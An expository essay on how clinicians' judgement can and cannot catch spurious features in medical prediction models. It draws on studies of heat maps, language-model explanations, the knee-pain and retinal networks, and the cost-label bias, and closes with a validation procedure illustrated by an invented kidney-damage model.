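This is a large effect, but nearly half of the students had thought of snow without any explanation. The cue was obvious, and the two mistakes made it easy to spot. Also, no comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have thought of snow just because they had a second look and a second chance to answer.

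The students had to judge the classifier and had studied how classifiers go wrong, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient and nobody had asked them to look for a fault in the model. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since explanations can help people who are already looking for a fault, if the fault is easy to see and looks out of place.

### When nobody knows which fault to look for

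The person checking a model seldom knows which spurious feature to look for. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known faults and tested whether someone who had not been told about the faults could find them using explanations.

The researchers used hand X-rays, from which a model estimates a child's stage of bone development, along with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To create a faulty model, they added a signal to all the training images in one category. For example, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background.

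The researchers tested whether each model relied on its signal, such as a tag. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not classified as "before puberty", added the signal, and measured what percentage the model then moved to that category. They called a model faulty if this figure exceeded 85%. To count as sound, a model had to stay below 10% for each of the three signals.

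The team then compared heat maps using a score of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and more than 0.75 high similarity. They defined three measures:

- The *known-signal measure* uses images with the tag. It compares the faulty model's heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high score is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* uses images without the tag. It compares the faulty model's heat map with the sound model's. A high score is bad, because the faulty model then looks normal.
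- The *false-alarm measure* makes the same comparison on images with the tag. A high score is bad here too, because the sound model then appears to rely on the tag.

| Scores of four heat-map methods for the tag | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| False alarm | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.45 to 0.69 |

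Guided backpropagation had the highest score in every row. It was the best at highlighting a tag that someone was looking for, but it also produced the most similar maps for faulty and sound models. All four methods tended to highlight the tag even when the model ignored it. None reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone don't quite support this. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 on both kinds of X-ray, which means the faulty model's maps did look different from the sound model's. But a hospital that buys a model has no sound copy to compare it with, and a heat map can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't have one.

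They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only half of the groups about possible spurious signals.

| Median rating of the faulty classifier | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
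| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Score for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made uninformed participants more cautious, but their median answer was a neutral 3, so they did not reject the faulty classifier. The only group that rejected it knew about the possible signals and saw a score for each named concept, such as "tag". Concept scores work only if someone thinks of the concept first. The influential training images did not help uninformed participants distinguish the models, since they gave both a 3.

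The participants were not clinicians and the pictures were of dogs, so the ratings are weak evidence about doctors. But a doctor who doesn't know what to look for has the same difficulty.

Newer methods can help identify what to look for. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a way to rank the visual concepts that matter to a model's answers about skin lesions. The ranking pointed to blue and purple skin markings, and the researchers confirmed their effect by adding similar marks to pictures of plain skin. When the researchers included a few worked examples in the model's instructions, the marks stopped affecting its answers on light skin but not on dark skin. The method found the markings without anyone naming them in advance, but a person still had to recognise surgical ink as irrelevant.

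### Explanations that look right

People usually judge an explanation by whether it is plausible, meaning whether it fits what they know about the disease. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study with 112 clinicians and developers. The clinicians looked for clinical plausibility, while the developers cared more about whether they could interpret the model. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model relied on. It can be plausible without being faithful, as when a heat map highlights the lungs even though the model used the edge of the film.

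With a false friend, an explanation can also be faithful and plausible even though the feature is spurious. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a model that warns of sepsis and an explanation that lists low blood pressure as the main factor. A clinician will conclude that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure drop. But the explanation describes the model, not the patient's illness, and the model may have learned some other association with low readings. For instance, nurses may measure blood pressure more often in patients who worry them, and so record more low values.

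CHAI also shows two brain scans that a model correctly classified as containing a tumour. The explanation for one highlights roughly the area of the tumour, while the explanation for the other highlights the eyeball. Any doctor would object to the second explanation, but someone who had seen only the first would have had no reason to doubt the model.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model trained on intensive-care records that used a priest's visit as a strong predictor of death. Somebody presumably calls a priest because the family or the staff expect the patient to die, so the visit reflects a human judgement. A lactate order has the same defect, but it is a familiar feature and doesn't look out of place.

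Plausibility helps a doctor at the bedside only if wrong predictions tend to come with stranger explanations than correct ones. Take an invented model that is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and gives a sensible-looking explanation for 90% of its correct predictions. The result depends on how its wrong predictions look:

| | Wrong predictions mostly look odd | Wrong predictions mostly look sensible |
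|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions with a sensible explanation | 40 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Correct when the explanation looks sensible | 720 of 760 (95%) | 720 of 880 (82%) |
| Correct when the explanation looks odd | 80 of 240 (33%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |

If the model's errors come from rulers and eyeballs, the first column applies, and checking the explanation is worth a doctor's time. If they come from false friends, a sensible explanation only raises the chance that the prediction is correct from 80% to 82%, though the doctor will probably feel much surer than that. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" to describe how persuasive explanations can create unwarranted trust, even when the advice is incorrect.

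Tests of explanations can miss this problem by design. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a study in which clinicians unknowingly received faulty explanations for ten insulin doses. The researchers made these explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features, and experts then checked that none of the results matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. This cleanly tests whether clinicians believe nonsensical explanations, but it leaves out the faulty explanations that would be hardest to recognise.

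Some explanations are also too specialised for the doctors who would use them. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned model that would use scans to detect cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, in people with lung cancer. The interviewers showed each clinician a list of features and their weights for an imaginary patient, and asked whether they could use it to spot something wrong with the model. Seven had said an explanation was essential, but only a few, all specialists in nuclear medicine, said they could use this one in a meaningful way. The clinicians who see the patients could not, so they might have missed a false friend on the list even if it looked unfamiliar.

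### Do heat maps help at all?

The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The increase from heat maps was not statistically significant, which matches the small gain they gave with Jabbour's standard model.

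In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. Such ratings don't measure whether heat maps help clinicians catch errors, and a map that leads clinicians to trust a faulty model does harm.

### Explanations written by a language model

Many AI tools can now explain a prediction in fluent prose. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested such explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some participants saw only a prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar pictures, or an explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can interpret images.

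The lay people had to tell harmless moles from melanoma in 12 pictures, and the model was wrong about two of them. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the model classified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole in the terms doctors use for melanoma, such as an asymmetrical shape. The text supported the prediction without showing whether the classifier had relied on, say, a ruler.

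The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a picture without a list of options. The model's wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Orson Xu, the lead author, told MIT News that "a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Medical students deferred to the model more than the physicians did on the same task, which supports his explanation.

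But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway cannot become less accurate by copying the model's wrong answer. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% and answered yes-or-no questions, so a wrong prediction could turn many correct answers into mistakes. The dermatology result is therefore weak evidence that doctors can resist a faulty model on tasks they normally do well.

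With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the model was wrong. But adding explanations to the model's predictions did not make diagnoses more accurate. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with predictions alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the model's. They called participants deferential if all their correct answers were on pictures the model also got right. When physicians saw the model's answer and a written explanation first, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher. Each of the eight conditions had about 19 of the 153 physicians, so the difference is about four people. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing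 the model's. This gives them an independent judgement to compare with the prediction, but if a false friend has misled the model, the clinician may well have reached the same wrong conclusion for a different reason.

### Physicians who saw how their patients did

Doctors might learn to distrust a faulty model by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

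| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
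| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and about 14 in the second. A physician who compared these totals would conclude that the labels worked. To see that the drug worked equally well in both groups, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

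This cannot explain the second experiment, in which about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physicians did. The drug was useless, but the physicians still rated it as moderately effective for everyone and more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. Vinas and colleagues suggest several causes, including automation bias and the habit of crediting a treatment when many patients recover after it.

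The physicians may have had good reason to trust the labels at first. They knew nothing about the disease or how the AI system worked, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds to object. Vinas and colleagues concede that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. The participants also had no patient histories, and the researchers took their word that they were doctors. But doctors in real hospitals rarely see 60 immediate, uncomplicated outcomes in a row. If physicians did not learn from such clear feedback, they are unlikely to discover a spurious feature from the scattered outcomes of their own patients.

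### Trust that follows reliability

Asking doctors whether they trust a model is a poor way to find out how much they rely on it, meaning what they do with its advice. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) calls reliance appropriate if users follow a model when it is correct and override it when it is not. It cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust explained at most 24% of the variation in reliance. Dermatologists with very high or very low trust tended to rely on the model too much or too little. In Vinas's first experiment, which involved different physicians, how reliable they considered the AI system had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

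Nobody can tell in advance which individual predictions are wrong, so doctors have to decide how much to rely on a model based on how reliable it is for each kind of patient. Suppose a pneumonia model is right for 90% of patients under 80 but, because of a spurious feature, for only 50% of older patients. A doctor working alone is right for 73% of patients in each group. Of 100 patients, 30 are aged 80 or over.

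| How the doctor uses the model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always follows it | 78 |
| Never follows it | 73 |
| Follows it only for patients under 80 | 85 |

A doctor who learned about the fault and stopped using the model would do worse than one who always followed it. If the model were right for only 30% of the older patients, though, always following it would give 72 correct diagnoses, one fewer than working alone. In both cases, following the model only for younger patients gives the best result.

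Finding one fault in a model is still a reason to look for others. The researchers who decided not to use their neural network for pneumonia acted reasonably, because they did not know which patients it was reliable for, whereas the doctor in the invented example does.

This knowledge has to come from results for separate groups of patients, and someone has to give those results to the doctors who use the model. A heat map for a single patient does not provide it, and neither does a doctor's impression of the model. The relevant groups are hard to identify for a false friend, because nobody suspects the feature.

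### Overruling a model in court

A doctor with good reason to overrule a model may still hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on a study in the journal *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

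Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the condition than if it had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was there. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in one case and 78.7% in the other. A smaller share did so when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

In both cases, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm usually harms nobody, so no jury hears about it. Doctors therefore see a legal risk in rejecting an alarm and little legal benefit in doing so correctly. Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. The same legal incentive would also push doctors towards the error in Jabbour's experiment, where the biased model led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not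 have.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates could make them fairer to doctors, but only if the rates apply to the case. For example, the skin classifier that reacted to surgical ink gave far more false alarms on marked lesions than on unmarked ones. Jurors who heard only the false-alarm rate for unmarked lesions would trust an alarm about a marked lesion too much, and a dermatologist who had ignored that alarm because of the ink would look careless.

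Bettelheim also cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that adopt AI or regulators. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and for AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the association has also published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. This division makes sense for spurious features, because a doctor looking at one patient's heat map usually lacks the data to find them, while the developer and the hospital can compare results across thousands of patients.

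## The knee-pain model that found what radiologists' grading missed

The clinicians in Jabbour's study trusted a model they should have doubted, but clinicians can also wrongly reject a model that has detected something real. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a neural network that predicted patients' self-reported knee pain from X-rays. Black patients report more knee pain than others. The network's score accounted for far more of that gap than the radiologists' standard grade did, though nobody yet knows which features of the X-rays the score was based on.

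### The standard grade and the gap in pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a gradual breakdown of the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. They look mainly for bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The scale dates from 1957, and its developers worked with white British populations. Its grades match pain poorly, since some people with a badly damaged joint feel little pain and others with a normal X-ray feel a great deal.

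Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade from radiologists. Many researchers took this as a sign that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. This inference assumes that the grade captures all the damage in the joint. The source of the pain affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy can help only with causes inside the knee.

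Pierson and colleagues used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same study that supplied the X-rays for the beer experiment. They had 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit, from 4,172 people at five American sites. Patients rated their pain on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100. The team trained and tuned the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

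| Groups compared | Gap in pain, in points | Share accounted for by the grade | Share accounted for by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

"Accounted for" means the gap shrinks when researchers compare patients with equally severe disease. The gap between Black and other patients was still 9.7 points among those with the same grade, but 6.1 points among those with the same network score.

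Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told Stanford that "the pain is in the knee" (Stanford HAI, *A Better Measuring Stick*, 2021). The data don't fully support this claim, since more than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained. Among all patients, the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

### Could the network have recognised the clinic or the patient?

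A network can easily identify which site took an X-ray in this study, and pain may differ between sites. The researchers therefore trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. A network that had only learned each site's average pain could not have used that to predict pain at a new site. On average, the score still accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. This is the strongest of their checks, but all five sites belonged to one study, and the researchers want tests in independent populations.

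They also compared patients who were alike in other respects. Before adjustment, a one-point difference in predicted pain went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. After the team adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, weight, past injuries, smoking, drinking and several other characteristics, the difference was 0.77 points. It would have dropped to about zero if the network had only been detecting these characteristics.

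The score could partly reflect race itself, because networks can infer race from some medical images. It still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and predicted it better than the radiologists' grade within each group. But these results don't rule out a score that combines knee damage with race. Suppose, in an invented example, that the racial gap in pain is 10 points and damage visible on the X-ray causes 2 of them. A network measures this damage correctly, but also predicts 3 extra points of pain for anyone it recognises as Black. Among patients with the same score, the gap would be 5 points. The score would seem to account for half of the gap, though visible knee damage caused only a fifth of it.

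The team also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. Its score still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. Pierson and colleagues think that a diverse training set let the network learn about damage it would otherwise have missed. Some of the difference could also come from recognising race, so the evidence that the score reflects damage is stronger for the first fifth of the gap than for the full 43%.

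The researchers covered one small region of the image at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the example they published, the regions that mattered to the prediction were in and around the joint. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since Zech's networks could identify a hospital from most parts of a chest X-ray.

The score also predicted later pain. Among patients who started with the same pain, those with a score one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Radiologists' grades of their knees also worsened slightly more.

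### What stayed unexplained

The researchers tested whether the network had simply given new weights to signs that radiologists already know. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, such as spurs and cysts, together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. But the score predicted pain just as well after the team adjusted for them, so the known signs do not seem to be the source of the network's advantage. The test is limited because radiologists had scored most of these features only in people who developed arthritis in at least one knee, and the team entered zero for everyone else.

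Pierson and colleagues say they could not determine which features of the knee the network used. Radiologists therefore cannot learn to see those features, or notice when an unrelated fault in an image resembles them.

How the damage arose is also unknown. Kessler Scholars Collaborative's *Socioeconomic status, perceptions of pain, and the gradient in disability insurance* summarises research on why less educated people have more knee pain. Physical demands at work and obesity each explained about a third of the difference, while sensitivity to stress explained little or none. The first two could plausibly damage the joint itself, which would fit the network's result for education, but the summary does not cover race.

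### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

Researchers have made more progress in explaining another unexpected signal. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUROC of 0.97, although ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

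Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then trained a network on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. It had an AUROC of 0.93 and was right for 86.5% of held-back photographs. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which were taken with a different camera and came from patients with much more eye disease.

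Most of that drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, the central spot that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 85.4% of patients without such disease and 69.4% of those with it. This suggests the network used the anatomy around the fovea, though disease could also have disrupted the image in other ways. A separate study, *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUROC of 0.80 on photographs from routine care.

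A shortcut is also less likely here than in the beer experiment. Clinics generally photograph men and women with the same cameras, so recognising the clinic does little to help a model guess a patient's sex.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out how male and female eyes differ. They trained a network on healthy eyes only, so that it could not use diseases that are more common in one sex. They then used heat maps, and pictures the network had altered to look more male or more female, to come up with 14 possible differences, which they measured in 100 new photographs.

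Nine of the differences were statistically significant, and when the team measured these in another 400 photographs, they found five of them again. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel area in the upper quarter on the temple side, and a darker zone around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The second round was necessary because the difference in the number of branches shrank from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27, which is small enough that a randomly chosen man would have more branches than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time.

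The team then showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, and asked which was the man. They were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, they were right 65.9% of the time. This figure is directly comparable to an AUROC, and the team's network scored 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. No group practised without first learning about the five differences, so practice alone may have produced some of the improvement.

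Other researchers started from clinical measurements. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that combining the colour around the disc, the disc's shape and the position of the vessels predicted sex in young adults with an AUROC of about 0.78. Delavari and colleagues object that this group tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for chance findings. Still, two teams using different methods both found differences in the vessels and in the area around the disc.

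These differences do not fully explain an AUROC of 0.97, and other features may account for the rest. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* describes heat maps that highlighted the centre of the retina in diabetic women and the optic disc and vessels in diabetic men. The paper offers this pattern only as a hypothesis.

### When a clinician's objection is strong

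A doctor who objects that asthmatic patients go straight to intensive care has explained how the records could make asthma look safe, and what to check. There was a similar objection to the knee network, that it might recognise the site, but this became much weaker when the network worked at sites that were not in its training data.

The objection that radiologists have never seen such a sign in a knee is much weaker, because it does not suggest how the data could have misled the network. Radiologists' grades explained only 10% of the variation in pain, so it would not be surprising if radiologists had missed something. Ophthalmologists' failure to see sex in retinal photographs was similarly poor evidence that the photographs did not show it, since 31 people with no experience of such photographs learned to tell sex from them just as well as the ophthalmologists did.

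Naming a mechanism that could make a feature spurious does not prove that it is, since an inventive critic can think of one for almost any feature. But the objection deserves attention because someone can test the mechanism. Unease without a mechanism may also be worth following up, as when a radiologist feels that an image looks wrong and later realises that a machine processed it differently. Until someone finds such a cause, though, unfamiliarity is a poor reason to delete a feature. Clinicians misjudge familiar variables too; the San Francisco raters, for example, underestimated the danger of high urea.

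### Models that only repeat what experts believe

Pierson and colleagues also trained a network to predict the radiologists' grade, to check that their method worked. Its predictions explained 87% of the variation in the grade, and a panel of radiologists would probably have approved of it. But even a network that matched the grade perfectly would have accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain. The pain network's scores, sorted into five levels, matched the grade for only 49% of knees, so a reviewer who took the grade as the truth would have judged it a bad model.

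*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that a model trained on clinicians' assessments cannot outperform them. It recommends training models to predict outcomes such as death or reported pain instead, where possible. However, the paper overstates its main example when it says that the knee model eliminated the racial disparities.

Experts can also limit what researchers look for. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* warns that "current dogmas" may keep specialists from thinking of new signs of disease. The penalty that Gennatas and colleagues put on disputed rules has a similar drawback, because it would weaken a real discovery along with the faults.

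### Should unfamiliar features need more proof?

The usual reply is that most surprising features turn out to be spurious, so they should face more tests. In an invented example, 80 of 100 familiar features are real, but only 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones are. A test at a new hospital passes 90% of real features and 20% of spurious ones. Of the features that pass, 95% of the familiar ones are real, compared with 53% of the unfamiliar ones. A second, independent test with the same pass rates raises the figure for unfamiliar features to 84%.

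The reply is sound but limited. *Assessing Pain Research*, a review, calls the knee result uncommon because machine learning more often risks preserving or widening disparities. Even a real signal may not transfer well to other groups. HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (2026) reports on a model that estimated people's age with an average error of 2.78 years in the researchers' own data. The error was 3.39 years in one outside group and 8.63 years in a second, larger one.

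But the calculation assumes that familiar features are usually real, and a hospital that tests only the surprising ones will miss false friends. The second test must also be able to fail for different reasons from the first, so a hospital with its own patients and equipment would add more than a sixth site in the same knee study.

The proof needed also depends on what doctors do with the score. Little evidence would be needed to justify a closer look at a patient whose X-ray has a low grade but a high score, but surgery would require much more. Pierson and colleagues calculate that if surgeons used the score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for a joint replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, and nobody has shown that an operation would relieve these patients' pain.

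Waiting for that evidence also puts patients at risk. In the same data, Black patients had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of receiving opioids, which are addictive. If the score is right, some of these patients have a treatable joint problem that the current grade misses.

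## How to use clinicians' judgement when validating a prediction model

Clinicians might have rejected the knee-pain network because nobody could name what it had found, yet many would accept a lactate order without a second thought. Their judgement is still worth having, because they know how patients, staff and machines produced the data. But a hospital has to ask for it at the right moments and check the answers. The pneumonia, intensive-care and sepsis cases together suggest a procedure with seven steps:

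1. State what the model is for and when it will make its prediction.
2. Trace how staff produced each variable and the outcome label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict.
3. Ask clinicians what they expect before they see the model.
4. Compare their expectations with what the model learned.
5. Turn each objection into a test on data.
6. Test the model at other hospitals and in separate groups of patients.
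7. Monitor the model in use, and give staff a way to report faults.

Take an invented hospital that wants a model to predict kidney damage after surgery.

### Purpose and timing

The hospital wants to warn doctors in time to stop drugs that can harm the kidneys. It specifies that at 6 am the model will estimate the risk of kidney damage in the next 48 hours for every adult on the surgical wards, and show the result to the doctor on the morning round.

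With this statement, data staff can remove any variable that nobody would have at 6 am, such as a blood result that the laboratory releases at 9. They can also see that the records don't fully match the decision, because the doctor needs to know the risk if the drugs continue, but the records include patients whose doctors stopped the drugs in time. They can't tell from the statement whether a value that exists at 6 am, such as an order for a kidney scan, is there because somebody already suspected the problem.

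### Where each value came from

Clinicians and data staff then go through the variables together. They ask who records each one, when, and for which patients it is missing. Data staff know how the database codes an empty field, but a nurse is more likely to know why nobody filled it in.

Even simple facts in a patient's record can depend on which clinician asked the question. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. The share of patients who reported using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, and differences between clinicians explained a fifth of the variation. A later survey found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

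Some predictors explicitly record a clinician's opinion. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, includes the doctor's judgement of whether any other diagnosis is less likely than a clot. A model that uses this item partly repeats the doctor's conclusion.

The same questions apply to the label. For ChestX-ray14, software extracted the label "emphysema" from radiologists' reports without distinguishing damaged air sacs in the lung from air trapped under the skin. According to Purkayastha and colleagues, 86% of the reviewed images labelled as lung emphysema actually showed air under the skin. A radiologist would notice this after looking at a few dozen images.

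Death is a less safe label than it seems, because many patients in intensive care die after doctors and families decide to stop treatment. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) point out in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that a model of hospital deaths is therefore largely predicting that decision.

The kidney model has a similar weakness. The hospital counts a patient as having kidney damage if creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, rises sharply in the blood. Detecting a rise requires a second blood test, so the hospital counts patients who were not retested as healthy. It could estimate how many cases it misses by retesting a random sample of patients.

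### Cost as a label for medical need

In the best-known case of a faulty label, reviewers could have approved every feature and still missed the problem. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

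The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including diagnoses, procedures and medications but not race, to predict the cost of a patient's care the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But cost measures the care people receive, which can be less than they need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination.

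The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label:

| What the model predicted | Share of Black patients among the 3% with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Conventional testing would not have exposed the fault, because it compares predictions with the label. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. To catch it beforehand, somebody had to ask why a patient's costs might be low. A social worker or family doctor could have answered that some people have low costs because they can't get treatment.

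Having doctors review individual patients hardly reduced the algorithm's bias. The system sent doctors information about everyone whose score was above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolling those patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked. Changing the label worked much better. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

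### Expectations before results

Before clinicians see the kidney model, the hospital asks them to write down whether each variable should raise or lower the risk and roughly by how much. The San Francisco team used rankings for this and looked for the largest gaps between clinicians' ratings and recorded deaths.

The kidney model relies most on urine output. This looks right, because failing kidneys make less urine, and the reviewers predict that patients with a normal output will be safer than average. The hospital then compares this with its records of 2,000 patients, 200 of whom had kidney damage:

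| Urine output | Patients | Had kidney damage |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 1,400 | 80 (6%) |
| Measured and normal | 450 | 87 (19%) |
| Measured and low | 150 | 33 (22%) |

Patients with a normal urine output had almost twice the average risk of 10%, and whether the output was low or normal made little difference. A nurse explains that staff measure urine every hour only in patients with a catheter, and that they leave the catheter in when a patient worries them. Urine output is therefore a false friend in this model, and a reviewer who had seen only a list of important variables would have approved of it.

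### What five reviewers find and miss

Suppose the kidney model has 25 features, five of them spurious. Five reviewers work independently, and each has a 30% chance of spotting any given spurious feature and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any given sound one. The chance that at least one reviewer spots a given spurious feature is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but the chance that at least one wrongly flags a given sound feature is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

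| The hospital acts on a flag from | Spurious features flagged, of 5 | Sound features flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer working alone | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| At least one of five reviewers | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| At least two of five reviewers | 2.4 | 1.6 |

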